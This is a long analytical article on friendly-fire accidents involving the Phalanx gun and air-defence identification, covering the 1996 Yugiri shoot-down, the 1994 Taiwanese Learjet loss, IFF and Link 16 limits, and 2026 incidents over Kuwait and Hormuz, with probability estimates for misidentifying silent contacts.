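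Keeping the sector in the right place is difficult. If two ships 4.5 km apart are moving across each other's line of sight at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the bearing from one to the other changes by more than 7 degrees in a minute. At 1 km it changes by about 31 degrees. If an operator sets the sector by hand, it will soon no longer cover the other ship. The gun needs continual updates on the other ship's position, from other radars on its own ship or by data link, but Phalanx is designed to work mainly from the radars on its own mount.

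Barring a sector also gives up some protection. A missile flying straight at a ship stays on nearly the same bearing, so one that starts inside the barred sector will probably remain there. If missiles were equally likely to come from every direction, a 13-degree sector would contain about one in 27 of them. The risk may be much higher when a friendly ship lies between the gun and an enemy coast. Ships off a hostile shore can reduce this risk by keeping one another out of the direction from which missiles will probably come, though their other duties may not allow it.

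### Spacing ships

Ships could also stay more than 5.5 km apart, so that no stray Phalanx round can travel from one to another. This is easy in an exercise on the open ocean. *Iwo Jima* must have been closer than that to *El Paso*, since the rounds reached it, but 80 miles out in the Atlantic the ships had plenty of room to spread out. Even in combat, ships this far apart would lose little of the protection their guns give each other, because a Phalanx can barely defend anything beyond 1.5 km.

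Spreading ships out interferes with their work, because they have to come close together to transfer fuel and stores and to land troops. They also have less room to spread out when they must stay in water cleared of mines, such as the water *Jarrett* had passed through to join *Missouri*.

A distance that is safe for one gun may also be far too short for another. In July 1983, a fault in a gunnery computer led the frigate USS *George Philip* to fire a 3-inch shell towards a Mexican merchant ship during a drill off San Francisco, according to the accident list at the Comms Museum. The Navy said the shell landed nine miles behind the merchant ship, while some of the crew said one mile. Merchant ships do not follow a fleet's spacing plan, so the crew of the firing ship has to check for them.

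### Holding fire and coordinating decoys

A crew can avoid many of these accidents by keeping the gun out of automatic mode until it is needed, or by stopping it after the first hit. In an exercise with a single drone there is usually no reason not to, but in a war zone it can be disastrous. The captain of USS *Stark*, the frigate that Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, told reporters that the ship normally kept its Phalanx in manual mode because the gun might otherwise shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew instead put the gun on standby about a minute before the first hit. In both accounts, the precaution left the gun unable to fire by itself when the missile arrived.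 The crew also had very little warning, so the gun's mode was only part of the reason for the loss.

Ships can also agree on rules for using decoys, such as warning the others before launching chaff or launching it only on the side away from them. But a rule that delayed the launch could do more harm than the accident it prevented. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* says that flares and chaff confused the missile's guidance and that it crossed close behind the battleship. A direct hit from the Silkworm would have been far worse than four stray rounds.

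It would be safer to leave the decoys alone and bar neighbouring guns from firing along the bearing of the chaff as soon as a ship launches it. There is hardly any time for this. According to the Los Angeles Times guide, ships use chaff when a missile is less than 2 miles away and Phalanx at 1 mile, and a missile as fast as the one fired at *Missouri* covers the mile between them in 5 or 6 seconds. A radio call between crews would probably come too late, so the ships' computers would have to pass the warning automatically. But the neighbouring gun would then be unable to fire along that bearing even if a second missile came through the chaff.

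## Holding fire until the friendly aircraft is clear: the 1996 Yugiri incident

Barring a gun from firing in a particular sector can protect a friendly ship, because a ship's bearing changes slowly. It does little to protect an aircraft towing a practice target past a warship, because the target follows the aircraft through the same air and the gun has to fire there. The crew instead holds fire until the aircraft has passed and only the target is still approaching. On 4 June 1996 the crew of the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* fired too soon, and the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the American jet towing the target.

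### The drill and the shoot-down

*Yugiri* was about 1,550 miles west of Hawaii for Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational naval exercise held every two years. The 1996 exercise involved 44 ships, 250 aircraft and 30,000 people, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake*. *Yugiri* carried two Phalanxes, one on each side.

The jet was an A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft from the carrier USS *Independence*. Lieutenant Commander William Royster was flying it, with Lieutenant Keith Douglas as bombardier-navigator. It was towing a radar-reflecting target, about 2 metres long, on a long cable. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the jet's height as 700 feet (213 metres) and its speed as 340 knots (175 metres per second). The drill tested how quickly *Yugiri* could respond to a threat from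 the air. The crew was to identify the jet overhead, then find the target and fire at it.

The jet approached from the ship's left at about 4.15 pm local time. (It was the evening of 3 June in Hawaii, so some accounts give that date.) The gun on that side opened fire at 50 rounds a second and hit the middle of the fuselage. The engines caught fire, the hydraulics failed and the jet began to spin. Both men ejected, and the jet fell into the sea on the other side of the ship. A motor launch from *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes, and a helicopter took them back to the carrier. Royster needed surgery for cuts to his face, while Douglas had only grazes and soon returned to duty.

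Japan apologised at once. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996), American and Japanese officials stopped the ships from using live ammunition until an investigation was complete, but the US Navy expected the rest of the exercise to continue. The accident was especially embarrassing for Japan because one of its F-15 fighters had shot down another during training the previous November.

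### From mechanical trouble to human error

The first explanation was mechanical trouble in the Phalanx gun, which Tensuke Kobayashi, a Japanese navy official, said may have caused the accident. The Spokesman-Review's *War-Game Accident Downs Plane* quoted him as saying, "Apparently the missiles were launched when they weren't meant to be," by which he meant the gun's rounds. A Pentagon spokesman told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that he knew of no explanation yet, and that both the Japanese force and the US 7th Fleet were looking into it. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* left out Kobayashi's "may" and reported that mechanical trouble "was blamed".

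Some Japanese defence officials also said that the American-made gun was supposed to have a program that prevented it from shooting down the plane. This is hard to reconcile with the tests that Phalanx applies to a contact's range, heading and speed. A towed target flies at the same speed as the jet towing it and on almost the same course. If the crew set the minimum speed low enough for the gun to engage the target, the gun could also engage the jet. The officials may have meant another safeguard, such as a barred sector or a height limit, but the press reports do not describe one.

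Japan's navy soon abandoned the mechanical explanation, and its chief attributed the accident to human error by *Yugiri*'s crew while the inquiry was still going on, according to Aviation Week's *FRIENDLY-FIRE PROBE CONTINUES*. Japan's Defense Agency released its findings on 23 October. The gunnery officer had given the order to fire "before contact was made" with the plane to confirm its position, a navy spokesman said in The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996). The agency also faulted the captain for not noticing the officer's mistake, and planned to discipline both men.

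There is some reason to trust this conclusion, since the agency blamed two of its own officers when it could have gone on blaming an American manufacturer. But the public evidence is thin. The inquiry's report does not seem to be online in Japanese or English, and the four-paragraph newspaper item doesn't give the gun's mode, the length of the cable or what the radar was tracking.

Later accounts often say instead that the officer ordered fire before the A-6E was out of the gun's engagement envelope. They cite the same newspaper item, which doesn't mention an envelope, so the phrase may be an inference or may come from another source. According to the newspaper, the officer did not check where the jet was, which would have been a mistake even if the jet had been miles away. An officer who had checked and received a wrong answer could still have ordered fire with the jet inside the envelope,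 as the later accounts describe. Both versions are probably true of this accident, but the newspaper's wording is closer to the inquiry and identifies the step that the officer missed.

### How a crew confirms that the jet has passed

"Contact" in the newspaper item most likely means a radio call to the pilot, though a translator could have used the word for a sighting or a radar track. An accident in Taiwan less than two years earlier shows how such a call works and how it can go wrong.

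On 17 September 1994, a Learjet was towing a target past the Taiwanese frigate *Cheng Kung* during a rehearsal for a military exercise. Under the normal procedure, the pilot would report that he was "on top" and that the ship was cleared to fire. The crew could fire only after the ship's controller had repeated the clearance. That day the controller told the pilot to "prepare on top", and the pilot replied "OK, ready". The weapons officer took this as clearance and engaged the Phalanx. It opened fire 3.9 seconds too early and killed all four people on the Learjet. At 250 knots, the Learjet would have flown about 500 metres in that time.

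Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense investigated and found a series of human errors. It considered the captain's failure to post a lookout for the jet the most serious. The captain had also ordered automatic mode because he worried the gun would fire too late. The weapons officer had asked the crew to report only the target's track, not the jet's, so he couldn't be sure which of them the gun was following. A remote panel had a button that would have stopped the gun, but the crew wasn't using the panel.

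Taiwan's investigation was far more detailed than anything public about *Yugiri*, and the Japanese crew may not have made the same errors. But both accidents happened because an officer released the gun without knowing whether the jet had passed. A radio call is a weak safeguard if the phrase for "get ready" sounds much like the phrase for "I am clear".

### How long the cable was

Whether *Yugiri*'s crew had any safe moment to fire depends on the length of the tow cable, and accounts of that length differ by a factor of about 60. Toshinori Yanagiya, the Japanese official in charge of military training, gave about 100 metres. The Seattle Times reports 100 yards, and adds that aircraft typically tow such targets as much as three miles behind them. The Virginian-Pilot's report of 5 June gives at least 2 miles (3.2 km), and The War Zone attributes a figure of about 2.5 miles (4 km) to American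 officials. The longest distance, 5.5 to 6 km, comes from *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), a user-written entry that Aviation Safety Network does not vouch for.

A long cable is much more likely. Only one official gave the short figure, when Japanese officials were still blaming the gun, and others in Tokyo spoke of a target "towed far behind" the plane. Taiwan's target-towing flights normally used 13,000 to 15,000 feet of cable (4 to 4.6 km), close to the American figure. The inquiry's finding that the gunnery officer gave the order too early also suggests a long cable, because it implies that the order would have been right at a later moment. With a 100-metre cable, there would have been almost no such moment.

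### The timing of an overhead pass

Nobody has published the jet's exact path, so this calculation is an illustration. Suppose the jet flies straight over the ship at speed $v$, towing the target directly behind it on a cable of length $L$, and the gun can fire at anything within a distance $r$. Let the jet be overhead at time zero. If we ignore its height, which makes little difference at these distances, the jet is within that distance from $-r/v$ to $r/v$. The target comes within it at $(L-r)/v$ and passes overhead at $L/v$.

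The crew needs a period in which the target is within the firing distance and still approaching, and the jet has left. If the cable is longer than the firing distance, this period lasts

$$T = \frac{\min(r,\ L - r)}{v}$$

If the cable is shorter than the firing distance, $T$ is zero. The table uses a speed of 175 metres per second and a firing distance of 2 km, roughly where Phalanx opens fire in automatic mode.

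| Cable | Target's delay behind the jet | Time with both within 2 km | Time with the jet gone and the target approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.6 s | 22 s | None |
| 3.2 km | 18 s | 5 s | 7 s |
| 4 km | 23 s | None | 11 s |
| 5.5 to 6 km | 31 to 34 s | None | 11 s |

With a 4 km cable, the jet leaves the 2 km circle just as the target enters it. A longer cable adds a few seconds when neither is inside, but it doesn't give the crew more time to shoot. With a 100-metre cable, the jet and the target are inside together for almost the whole pass. The target stays inside for about half a second after the jet leaves, but by then it is flying away, so Phalanx would no longer treat it as a threat. A crew could hit a target on such a short cable only by firing very close to the jet.

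The contractor had shortened the Taiwanese Learjet's cable to 10,000 feet (3 km) so that the jet could turn away in time from the mountains close behind the beach. At 250 knots, with the same 2 km firing distance, this reduced the clear period from about 16 seconds to 8. The shorter cable did not cause the accident, because the gun fired before the Learjet had passed the ship, but it left less time to fire correctly. This may help to explain why the captain was afraid of firing too late.

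*Yugiri*'s order also seems to have come many seconds too early. According to Aviation Safety Network's entry, the jet was still approaching from the left when the left-hand gun hit it. If so, a target on a 4 km cable was more than 4 km away and would not come within 2 km for at least another 11 seconds. Only the jet was close enough for the gun to hit reliably. The crew could have waited for the jet to pass overhead and still had time to prepare for the target. The published finding doesn't explain why the officer didn't wait. He may have rushed because the drill tested how quickly the crew responded, or he may have thought the jet had already passed over.

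The calculation also shows why "out of the engagement envelope" is a poor instruction for a gunnery officer. If the envelope means the distance at which the gun can hit, the jet leaves it 11 seconds after passing overhead. If it means the conditions for automatic fire, the jet leaves it as soon as it passes overhead, because it is then moving away from the ship. A call of "on top" refers to a moment that both the pilot and a lookout can recognise.

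### What the radar was tracking

There are two accounts of how the gun came to be aimed at the jet. In one, the radar locked onto the jet from the start. In the other, the radar first found the target and then followed the cable forward to the jet. None of the 1996 press reports includes data from the gun that would show which account is correct.

The first account does not require a malfunction. The Intruder was much bigger than the target and arrived first, so it was also the more imminent threat. It was heading for the ship at 175 metres per second and would have passed all three of Phalanx's tests on any setting that allowed the gun to engage the target. The War Zone also says the crew got the Intruder in their sights instead of the target.

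If the cable was long, it is harder to explain how the radar could have followed it to the jet. With a 4 km cable, the jet would have been 4 km from the ship when the target was 8 km away, the range at which the tracking radar takes over. The jet would have come within 2 km of the ship after 11 seconds and passed overhead after 23. In that time the radar would have had to lock onto the target, lose it, and move its aim forward 4 km along a thin wire. This is not impossible, because the jet and the target were closing at the same speed and, in a straight approach, on the same bearing. With the jet 2 km away and the target at the same height, they would also have been only about 4 degrees apart in elevation. But the radar also measures range, and their ranges would have differed by about 4 km. If the cable was really 100 metres long, the radar could have moved from the target to the jet much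 more easily.

The first account is therefore more likely. The difference matters because if the radar had lost the correct target, that would have been a technical error, and the officials who first suspected the gun would have been partly right. Even so, waiting would probably have saved the jet. By the time a target on a 4 km cable was close enough to shoot at, the jet would have been 2 km away on the other side of the ship.

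### Did a machine attack a friend?

People often cite the *Yugiri* accident as a case of an automated weapon attacking its own side. The inquiry's finding rules out the possibility that the gun started firing without an order, but leaves open how much the gun did after the order. If the gun was in manual mode, a sailor may have responded to the order by firing at whatever the gun was tracking. The officer may instead have ordered the crew to release the gun in automatic mode, as the weapons officer did on *Cheng Kung*. In that case, the gun picked the jet as its target after a person had allowed it to fire.

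Those who see a machine error are right that the officer almost certainly did not mean to shoot at the jet, which makes this an unintended engagement. The officer decided when to fire, but the gun's target depended on what its radar was following. Phalanx could not detect that one of the two contacts had two men inside it, and only a later version had the camera that might have shown the crew where the gun was aiming. It is true that a person gave the order, but saying so can give the false impression that the person chose to fire at an American aircraft.

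Those who blame human error are right about what would have prevented the accident. A Phalanx in perfect working order could have shot down the jet in the same way, so repairing the gun would not have helped. The gun was known to be unable to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, which is why the drill required the crew to identify the jet before engaging the target. People on the ship also had information that the gun could not use. The weather was fine, and Aviation Safety Network's entry gives the visibility as about 20 km, a distance the jet would have taken almost two minutes to cover. A lookout should have been able to see it coming and call out when it passed overhead.

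The second reading explains the accident better. *Yugiri* is a good example of the danger to a friendly aircraft when a gun cannot recognise it and its safety depends on when one officer gives an order. It is a poor example of a weapon attacking a friend without an order, which is better illustrated by the burst that USS *Jarrett*'s gun fired at chaff in 1991.

The captain was supposed to catch a mistake like this, but he may have had very little time. According to the Virginian-Pilot's June report, a Phalanx can fire as little as two seconds after detecting a target. If the gun was already tracking the jet, the burst could have followed the order even sooner. To stop it, the captain would have had to hear the order, realise that the jet had not yet passed, and countermand it within a second or two. It would have been safer to keep the gun on standby until the pilot reported that he was overhead.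 With a 4 km cable, the crew would then have had 11 seconds to switch the gun on before the target came within 2 km.

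## Telling friend from foe

*Yugiri*'s crew knew that an American jet was on its way and what it would be towing. A ship in combat may have twenty aircraft returning in no fixed order, with missiles among them, and nearly all of them too far away for a lookout to see. Its crew can query a contact by IFF, compare it with the positions that friendly units share over Link 16, try to recognise it by radar or camera, or judge it by how it flies.

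### Question and reply

The radio that sends the IFF challenge is called an interrogator. The delay before the reply gives the range and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and a computer uses both to match the reply to a track. On fighters such as the F/A-18 and F-15E, the interrogator sends the challenge automatically when the radar detects a target, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Western forces change their codes at set times, so an enemy who records a reply cannot use it for long. Military transponders can also reply in the unencrypted modes that airliners use, but anyone can imitate those, so only an encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend.

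A friendly aircraft may fail to reply to an IFF interrogation for many reasons, which all look the same to the operator. Its transponder may be broken or switched off, or the crew may have loaded the wrong codes. In a tight turn, the aircraft's own body can block the antenna. The fault may also lie with the interrogating side, as it did on the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in 2024. IFF trouble contributed to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 as well.

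A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query almost always comes from a friend, but silence can come from an enemy aircraft or missile, a friend with a fault or, if the query is encrypted, a neutral airliner. A former US Air Force pilot described the usual procedure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A fighter pilot on air defence duty first queries the contact by IFF. If no friendly reply comes, the pilot flies closer to look. Even an aircraft flying with its transponder off is not a legitimate target, he said, unless it shows hostile intent, meaning behaviour that signals an imminent attack.

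A genuine reply can also mislead if it is assigned to the wrong track. This happened on USS *Vincennes* before it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026), a post on a Norwegian air defence blog. The ship received a civilian reply from the airliner and a military one that almost certainly came from an Iranian F-14 fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The officer responsible for air defence attributed both replies to the airliner. The same mistake could make a missile look friendly if it flew close to a friendly jet. A 3-degree antenna beam is about 2 km wide at a range of 40 km, so an interrogator that relied on the beam alone could not tell which of two contacts inside it, at about the same range, had answered.

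### Positions shared over Link 16

Aircraft, ships and ground units on Link 16 take turns transmitting short, encrypted bursts. Each unit regularly sends its identity and its position, which it gets from its own navigation equipment. A ship's computer compares these reports with its radar tracks and labels a track as friendly if it coincides with a report. Units also share the tracks of contacts they have detected, so a frigate that gets no IFF reply from a jet can still learn from another ship that the jet is friendly.

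An aircraft that doesn't appear on the Link 16 network may still be friendly, just as one that doesn't answer IFF may be. It may have no working Link 16 terminal, or it may be below the horizon of every unit that could receive its signal. Even when a report arrives, the computer has to match it to the right track. Link 16 divides time into frames of 12 seconds. If a jet flying at 250 metres per second reports once per frame, it travels 3 km between reports. The computer can use the jet's last speed and heading to predict its position, but the prediction will be wrong if the jet turns.

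Badly aligned sensors cause a more persistent error. A ship's radar that is misaligned by one degree shows an aircraft 100 km away about 1.7 km from its true position. The ship's display may then show one jet as two tracks: a friendly one at the position the jet reported and an unknown one at the position the radar measured. The operator could mistake the unknown track for an intruder flying beside the friend.

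A network also spreads mistakes. If one ship labels a jet as hostile, others receive the label, and an officer who sees it on two displays may take it for two independent judgements. Correct judgements help only if someone sends them. USS *Sides*, the nearest warship to *Vincennes*, had correctly identified the airliner, but its captain, according to Norsk Luftvern, kept this to himself because he assumed that the crew of *Vincennes*, with their more advanced equipment, knew better.

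### Appearance and behaviour

Radar can sometimes show what type of aircraft a contact is. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine alter the radar echo in a pattern that depends on the number of blades and how fast they turn. A computer can compare this pattern with a library of known engines. The method works best from the front or back of the engine, and poorly from the side. Other radars measure distance so finely that they get separate echoes from the nose, wings and tail, though these echoes also change with the angle of view.

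Identifying a contact by eye or camera requires clear air and a short distance. An F-15E is about 19 metres long. Seen from the side at 10 km, it spans 0.11 degrees, roughly a fifth of the width of the full moon, and it looks even smaller from the front. A telescopic camera shows more detail, but someone has to point it at the right contact first.

An aircraft's type may not show whose side it is on. The Iranian air force flew the American-designed F-14, and American and Kuwaiti pilots both fly versions of the F/A-18. Even when the side is known, the aircraft's next action is not. An American radar plane had labelled the Iraqi jet that attacked USS *Stark* in 1987 as friendly, according to Norsk Luftvern.

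Procedural identification, which relies on friendly aircraft keeping to their assigned routes, needs no equipment on the aircraft and works even if every radio fails. But an enemy who learns the route can follow it too, and friendly pilots are most likely to leave it when they are in trouble, such as when a damaged engine or low fuel gives them good reason to fly straight home.

### Twenty aircraft and two missiles

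Suppose that twenty friendly aircraft are returning to a group of ships while two enemy missiles approach. A ship interrogates all 22 contacts by IFF, and the missiles never reply. The probability that a silent contact is friendly then depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply.

If there are 20 friendly aircraft and two missiles, and 5 per cent of the friendly replies fail, one aircraft is silent on average, as are both missiles. A silent contact then has a one in three chance of being a friend. If half the replies fail, ten aircraft are silent on average, and the chance rises to five in six. The operator's screen looks much the same in both cases.

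With $N$ friendly aircraft, $M$ missiles and a share $f$ of friendly replies failing, the chance that a silent contact is a friend is

$$P(\text{friend} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{N f}{N f + M}$$

The ship can tell friend from foe more reliably if it also tests whether each contact flies like a missile, that is, low, fast and straight towards the ship. Suppose this test flags one friendly aircraft in ten and nine missiles in ten. If half the replies have failed, the test flags on average one of the ten silent friendly aircraft and 1.8 of the two missiles. The chance that a silent, flagged contact is a friend is then $1/2.8$, or about 36 per cent.

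| Friendly replies that fail | Silent friends | Missiles | Chance that a silent contact is a friend | The same, if it also flies like a missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 83% | 36% |
| 100% | 20 | 2 | 91% | 53% |

It is still terrible if 36 per cent of the contacts a ship fires at are friends, but that does not mean the ship should hold fire. The figures used earlier for Phalanx were 37 deaths if a missile hits the ship and 2 if the ship shoots down a jet. If half the replies fail, and every shot and every missile hits, holding fire would lead to 74 deaths. Firing at all twelve silent contacts would lead to 20, all of them friendly aircrew. Firing only at those that also fly like missiles would more than halve that, to about 9 expected deaths, 2 of them aircrew and the rest from a one-in-five chance that a missile gets through.

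All of this assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, so that a friend whose reply has failed is no more likely than any other friend to fly like a missile. Battle damage breaks this assumption, because it can knock out a transponder and also send the pilot home by the shortest route. If half of the ten silent aircraft flew like missiles instead of one in ten, five of them would pass the second test, and the chance that a contact passing both was a friend would rise from 36 to 74 per cent. A tracking error can have a similar effect if the radar gives an aircraft the wrong position and speed, because its reply may then not match the track, and the track may look like a missile's.

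Failures can also happen together. A 5 per cent failure rate might mean that each transponder has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, or that the ship's own interrogator fails on one mission in twenty, making all friends appear silent at once. The average number of silent friends is the same in both cases. But if the interrogator is the cause, every silent contact on the other nineteen missions is a missile, and the crew learns to treat it as one. When the interrogator fails, 20 of the 22 silent contacts are friends. A crew could guard against this by tracking how many known friends are answering, since a sudden drop suggests an equipment fault rather than a large number of enemies.

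### Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

When IFF fails, people usually try to identify the contact by sight, but they can get that wrong too. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq met two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots tried IFF without success. They then flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Mi-24 Hind gunships, and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board (*Hornet Downs Eagles*, The EurAsian Times).

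The pilots had followed the right order, interrogating the helicopters first and then checking them visually, but the second check was not independent of the first, because a pilot who has had no reply already half expects an enemy. The Black Hawks were also carrying external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds than usual.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, in the first week of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

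CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down the jets during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. According to the statement, Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and the cause was under investigation. The phrase "air defenses" does not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft.

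The rest comes mainly from unnamed sources. Three people familiar with the initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and shot down all three jets, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's unnamed sources blamed at least one F/A-18 and said that a missile from the ground was no longer the leading theory. One of the Journal's sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar picked up the American jets flying towards them, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026). An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

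Physical evidence supports these reports. Footage shows one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing, which suggests that a small warhead exploded behind it. The F/A-18 carries the Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. Its warhead weighs 9.4 kg, according to The Aviationist, less than half as much as the warheads on the radar-guided missiles the jet can carry. F-15E crews also get no automatic warning of a heat-seeking missile, which would explain why one of the jets was flying straight and level when it was hit. A later video appears to show the F/A-18 and an F-15E close together in a clear sky. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judges the video probably genuine, though nobody has confirmed it.

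Investigators have not publicly explained why the identification failed. The F-15Es may have had their transponders off or used the wrong codes, or the F/A-18's equipment may have been faulty. Norsk Luftvern mentions a theory that Iran jammed Kuwait's IFF, but adds that most analysts thought the Iranian jammers were too far away. None of these would fully explain the accident if the pilot was close enough to see the jets. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have wrongly directed the pilot to the F-15Es, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but the former pilot found even this barely plausible.

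TWZ considers it very unlikely that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, and it would be if the pilot had judged each jet separately. If the chance of mistaking an F-15E for an enemy at close range were one in a hundred, the chance of three independent mistakes in a row would be one in a million. But if the jets were flying together, the pilot may have decided once that the whole group was hostile and fired three times on that basis. The chance of all three mistakes would then be closer to one in a hundred.

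There seems to be no newer finding. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026), published on a Brazilian aviation site in late September, said that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire but does not identify the shooter or the cause. The single F/A-18 is therefore the best-supported explanation, but not an official one.

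### Whether AI played a part in Kuwait

Three days after the accident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked it to the debate over automated weapons. The article mentions the reports of an F/A-18 but says most people blamed a Patriot missile battery. It raises the possibility that the crew, the software or both had failed to recognise the jets' IFF replies. It offers no evidence that AI was involved and says the cause may never become public.

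For AI to have contributed, it must have either fired the missiles or helped to identify the jets as hostile. The first is hard to reconcile with how Kuwait's F/A-18s, bought in the early 1990s, fire missiles. According to the former pilot who spoke to TWZ, the pilot selects a Sidewinder, the radar locks onto a target almost at once, and the aircraft points the missile at it. The word "SHOOT" appears when the target is within the missile's reach, and the pilot presses the trigger to launch. The automation in the cockpit determines whether the missile can hit the target but does not help identify it as friendly or hostile.

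The second possibility is harder to rule out, because software in Kuwait's air defence network could have mislabelled the jets before a controller sent the pilot after them. No published report describes such software, and the reports that mention a controller suggest a human mistake. If a Patriot turned out to be responsible after all, that would suggest automation, since Patriot can classify targets and fire by itself, but it would not show that the battery was in automatic mode or that its software was AI in any sense beyond programmed rules.

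There is therefore currently no evidence for the suggestion. Norsk Luftvern also places the Kuwait incident in a long series of accidents with automated air defences, but it published its post on 3 March, before the reports about the F/A-18, and assumed that ground-based missiles hit the jets. If the later reports are right, a person misidentified friendly aircraft at close range in the Kuwait incident, as in the Black Hawk case.

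### An F-16 near Hormuz, 2026

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian forces had been firing drones and cruise missiles at ships. An unmanned boat picked up the pilot. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM said the pilot had ejected near the coast of Oman and the exact cause was under investigation. President Trump said that something could have hit the jet or that it could have had a fault.

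Unnamed officials told the New York Times that the leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, according to Antiwar.com's *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (2026). They said its pilot may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile without realising that the weapon had locked onto the other jet. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that officials also told CNN that American intelligence had seen no launch flashes on the ground and had intercepted Iranian officials asking who had shot down the jet. Hürriyet Daily News' *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz* cites the same officials as saying that the jet fell in Omani waters and that Iran generally aims its air defences at aircraft it believes to be in its own airspace.

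This suggests friendly fire but does not prove it. The Washington Post had first reported that the Pentagon suspected an Iranian missile. *Iranian missile or friendly fire?*, by Stephen N R, reports that Iran's Mehr news agency claimed Iranian defences had hit the jet and then withdrew the claim, while Iran's military blamed another F-16 but released no evidence. By 6 December CENTCOM had announced no finding, and CNN's sources had not ruled out enemy fire or mechanical failure.

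If the leading theory is right, the mistake differed from the one in Kuwait. In that case, the pilot correctly recognised an enemy missile but then fired at another contact, much as *Yugiri*'s crew meant to hit a towed target and hit the jet towing it. Better recognition of the missile would not have helped. From 5 km away, a jet chasing a missile 200 metres to one side of it appears only about 2 degrees from the missile. An IFF check would protect that jet only if the pilot or the aircraft's computer ran it on the exact contact the weapon was following, just before the shot.

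A US official told CNN that near-misses of this kind were common in the strait, because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down. The number of near-misses is probably a better guide to the danger than the number of jets lost, but no count is public. These cases show that trained people misidentify friends, sometimes in daylight and at close range, but they are hard to use as a baseline for machines because nobody has published how many times pilots in the same position got it right. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a machine that shot down one friend in a thousand encounters would be better or worse than the pilots over Hormuz.

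### The *Hessen* and the American drone

In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea from Houthi attacks as part of a European Union mission. On the evening of the 26th, it fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone that its crew could not identify. Germany's defence ministry soon confirmed that the frigate had fired at a drone that turned out not to be hostile. According to German press reports, the drone had given no IFF reply, checks with allies had not identified its owner, and both missiles fell into the sea because of a technical fault.

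Nothing public suggests that the missiles launched by themselves. According to the press account, the crew sensibly went beyond IFF and asked other forces in the area about the drone. But this check has the same weakness as IFF. Allies can confirm that a drone is theirs, but the lack of a reply may only mean that the question did not reach the right headquarters, or that the drone was on a mission its owners did not discuss. The *Hessen* and the Reaper belonged to allied countries but were not part of the same operation.

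An MQ-9 has a wingspan of about 20 metres and can carry a transponder, so in principle this failure is easy to fix. Switching the transponder on might reveal the drone to an enemy, but its operators could instead tell nearby ships where it will fly.

### Drones that cannot answer

Many smaller drones carry no IFF transponder. A military transponder adds weight, draws power and may cost more than the drone. Drones also often crash or fly one-way missions, and an enemy who recovered one with a transponder might learn something about its encryption codes. If hundreds of drones in a small area carried transponders, their replies could overlap and interfere with one another.

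The other methods of identification also work less well on drones. Few small drones have a Link 16 terminal. Small drones give a weak radar echo and can fly as slowly as a bird, and their propellers don't produce the patterns in the echo that help to identify a jet by its engine. A camera can show the model, but both sides may use the same commercial one. Flight behaviour is a poor guide because a friendly drone returning to its ship flies towards it slowly and low, as an attacking drone would.

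In terms of the earlier example, twenty friendly drones without transponders are friends whose replies always fail. With two enemy drones among them, a silent contact is a friend 91 per cent of the time, the same as the share of friends among all the contacts, so the crew learns nothing from IFF. If the flight test is also weaker because the drones fly alike, half of the friendly drones might pass it along with nine in ten of the enemy's. Ten friends and 1.8 enemies would then remain on average, and a contact that passes would still be a friend about 85 per cent of the time.

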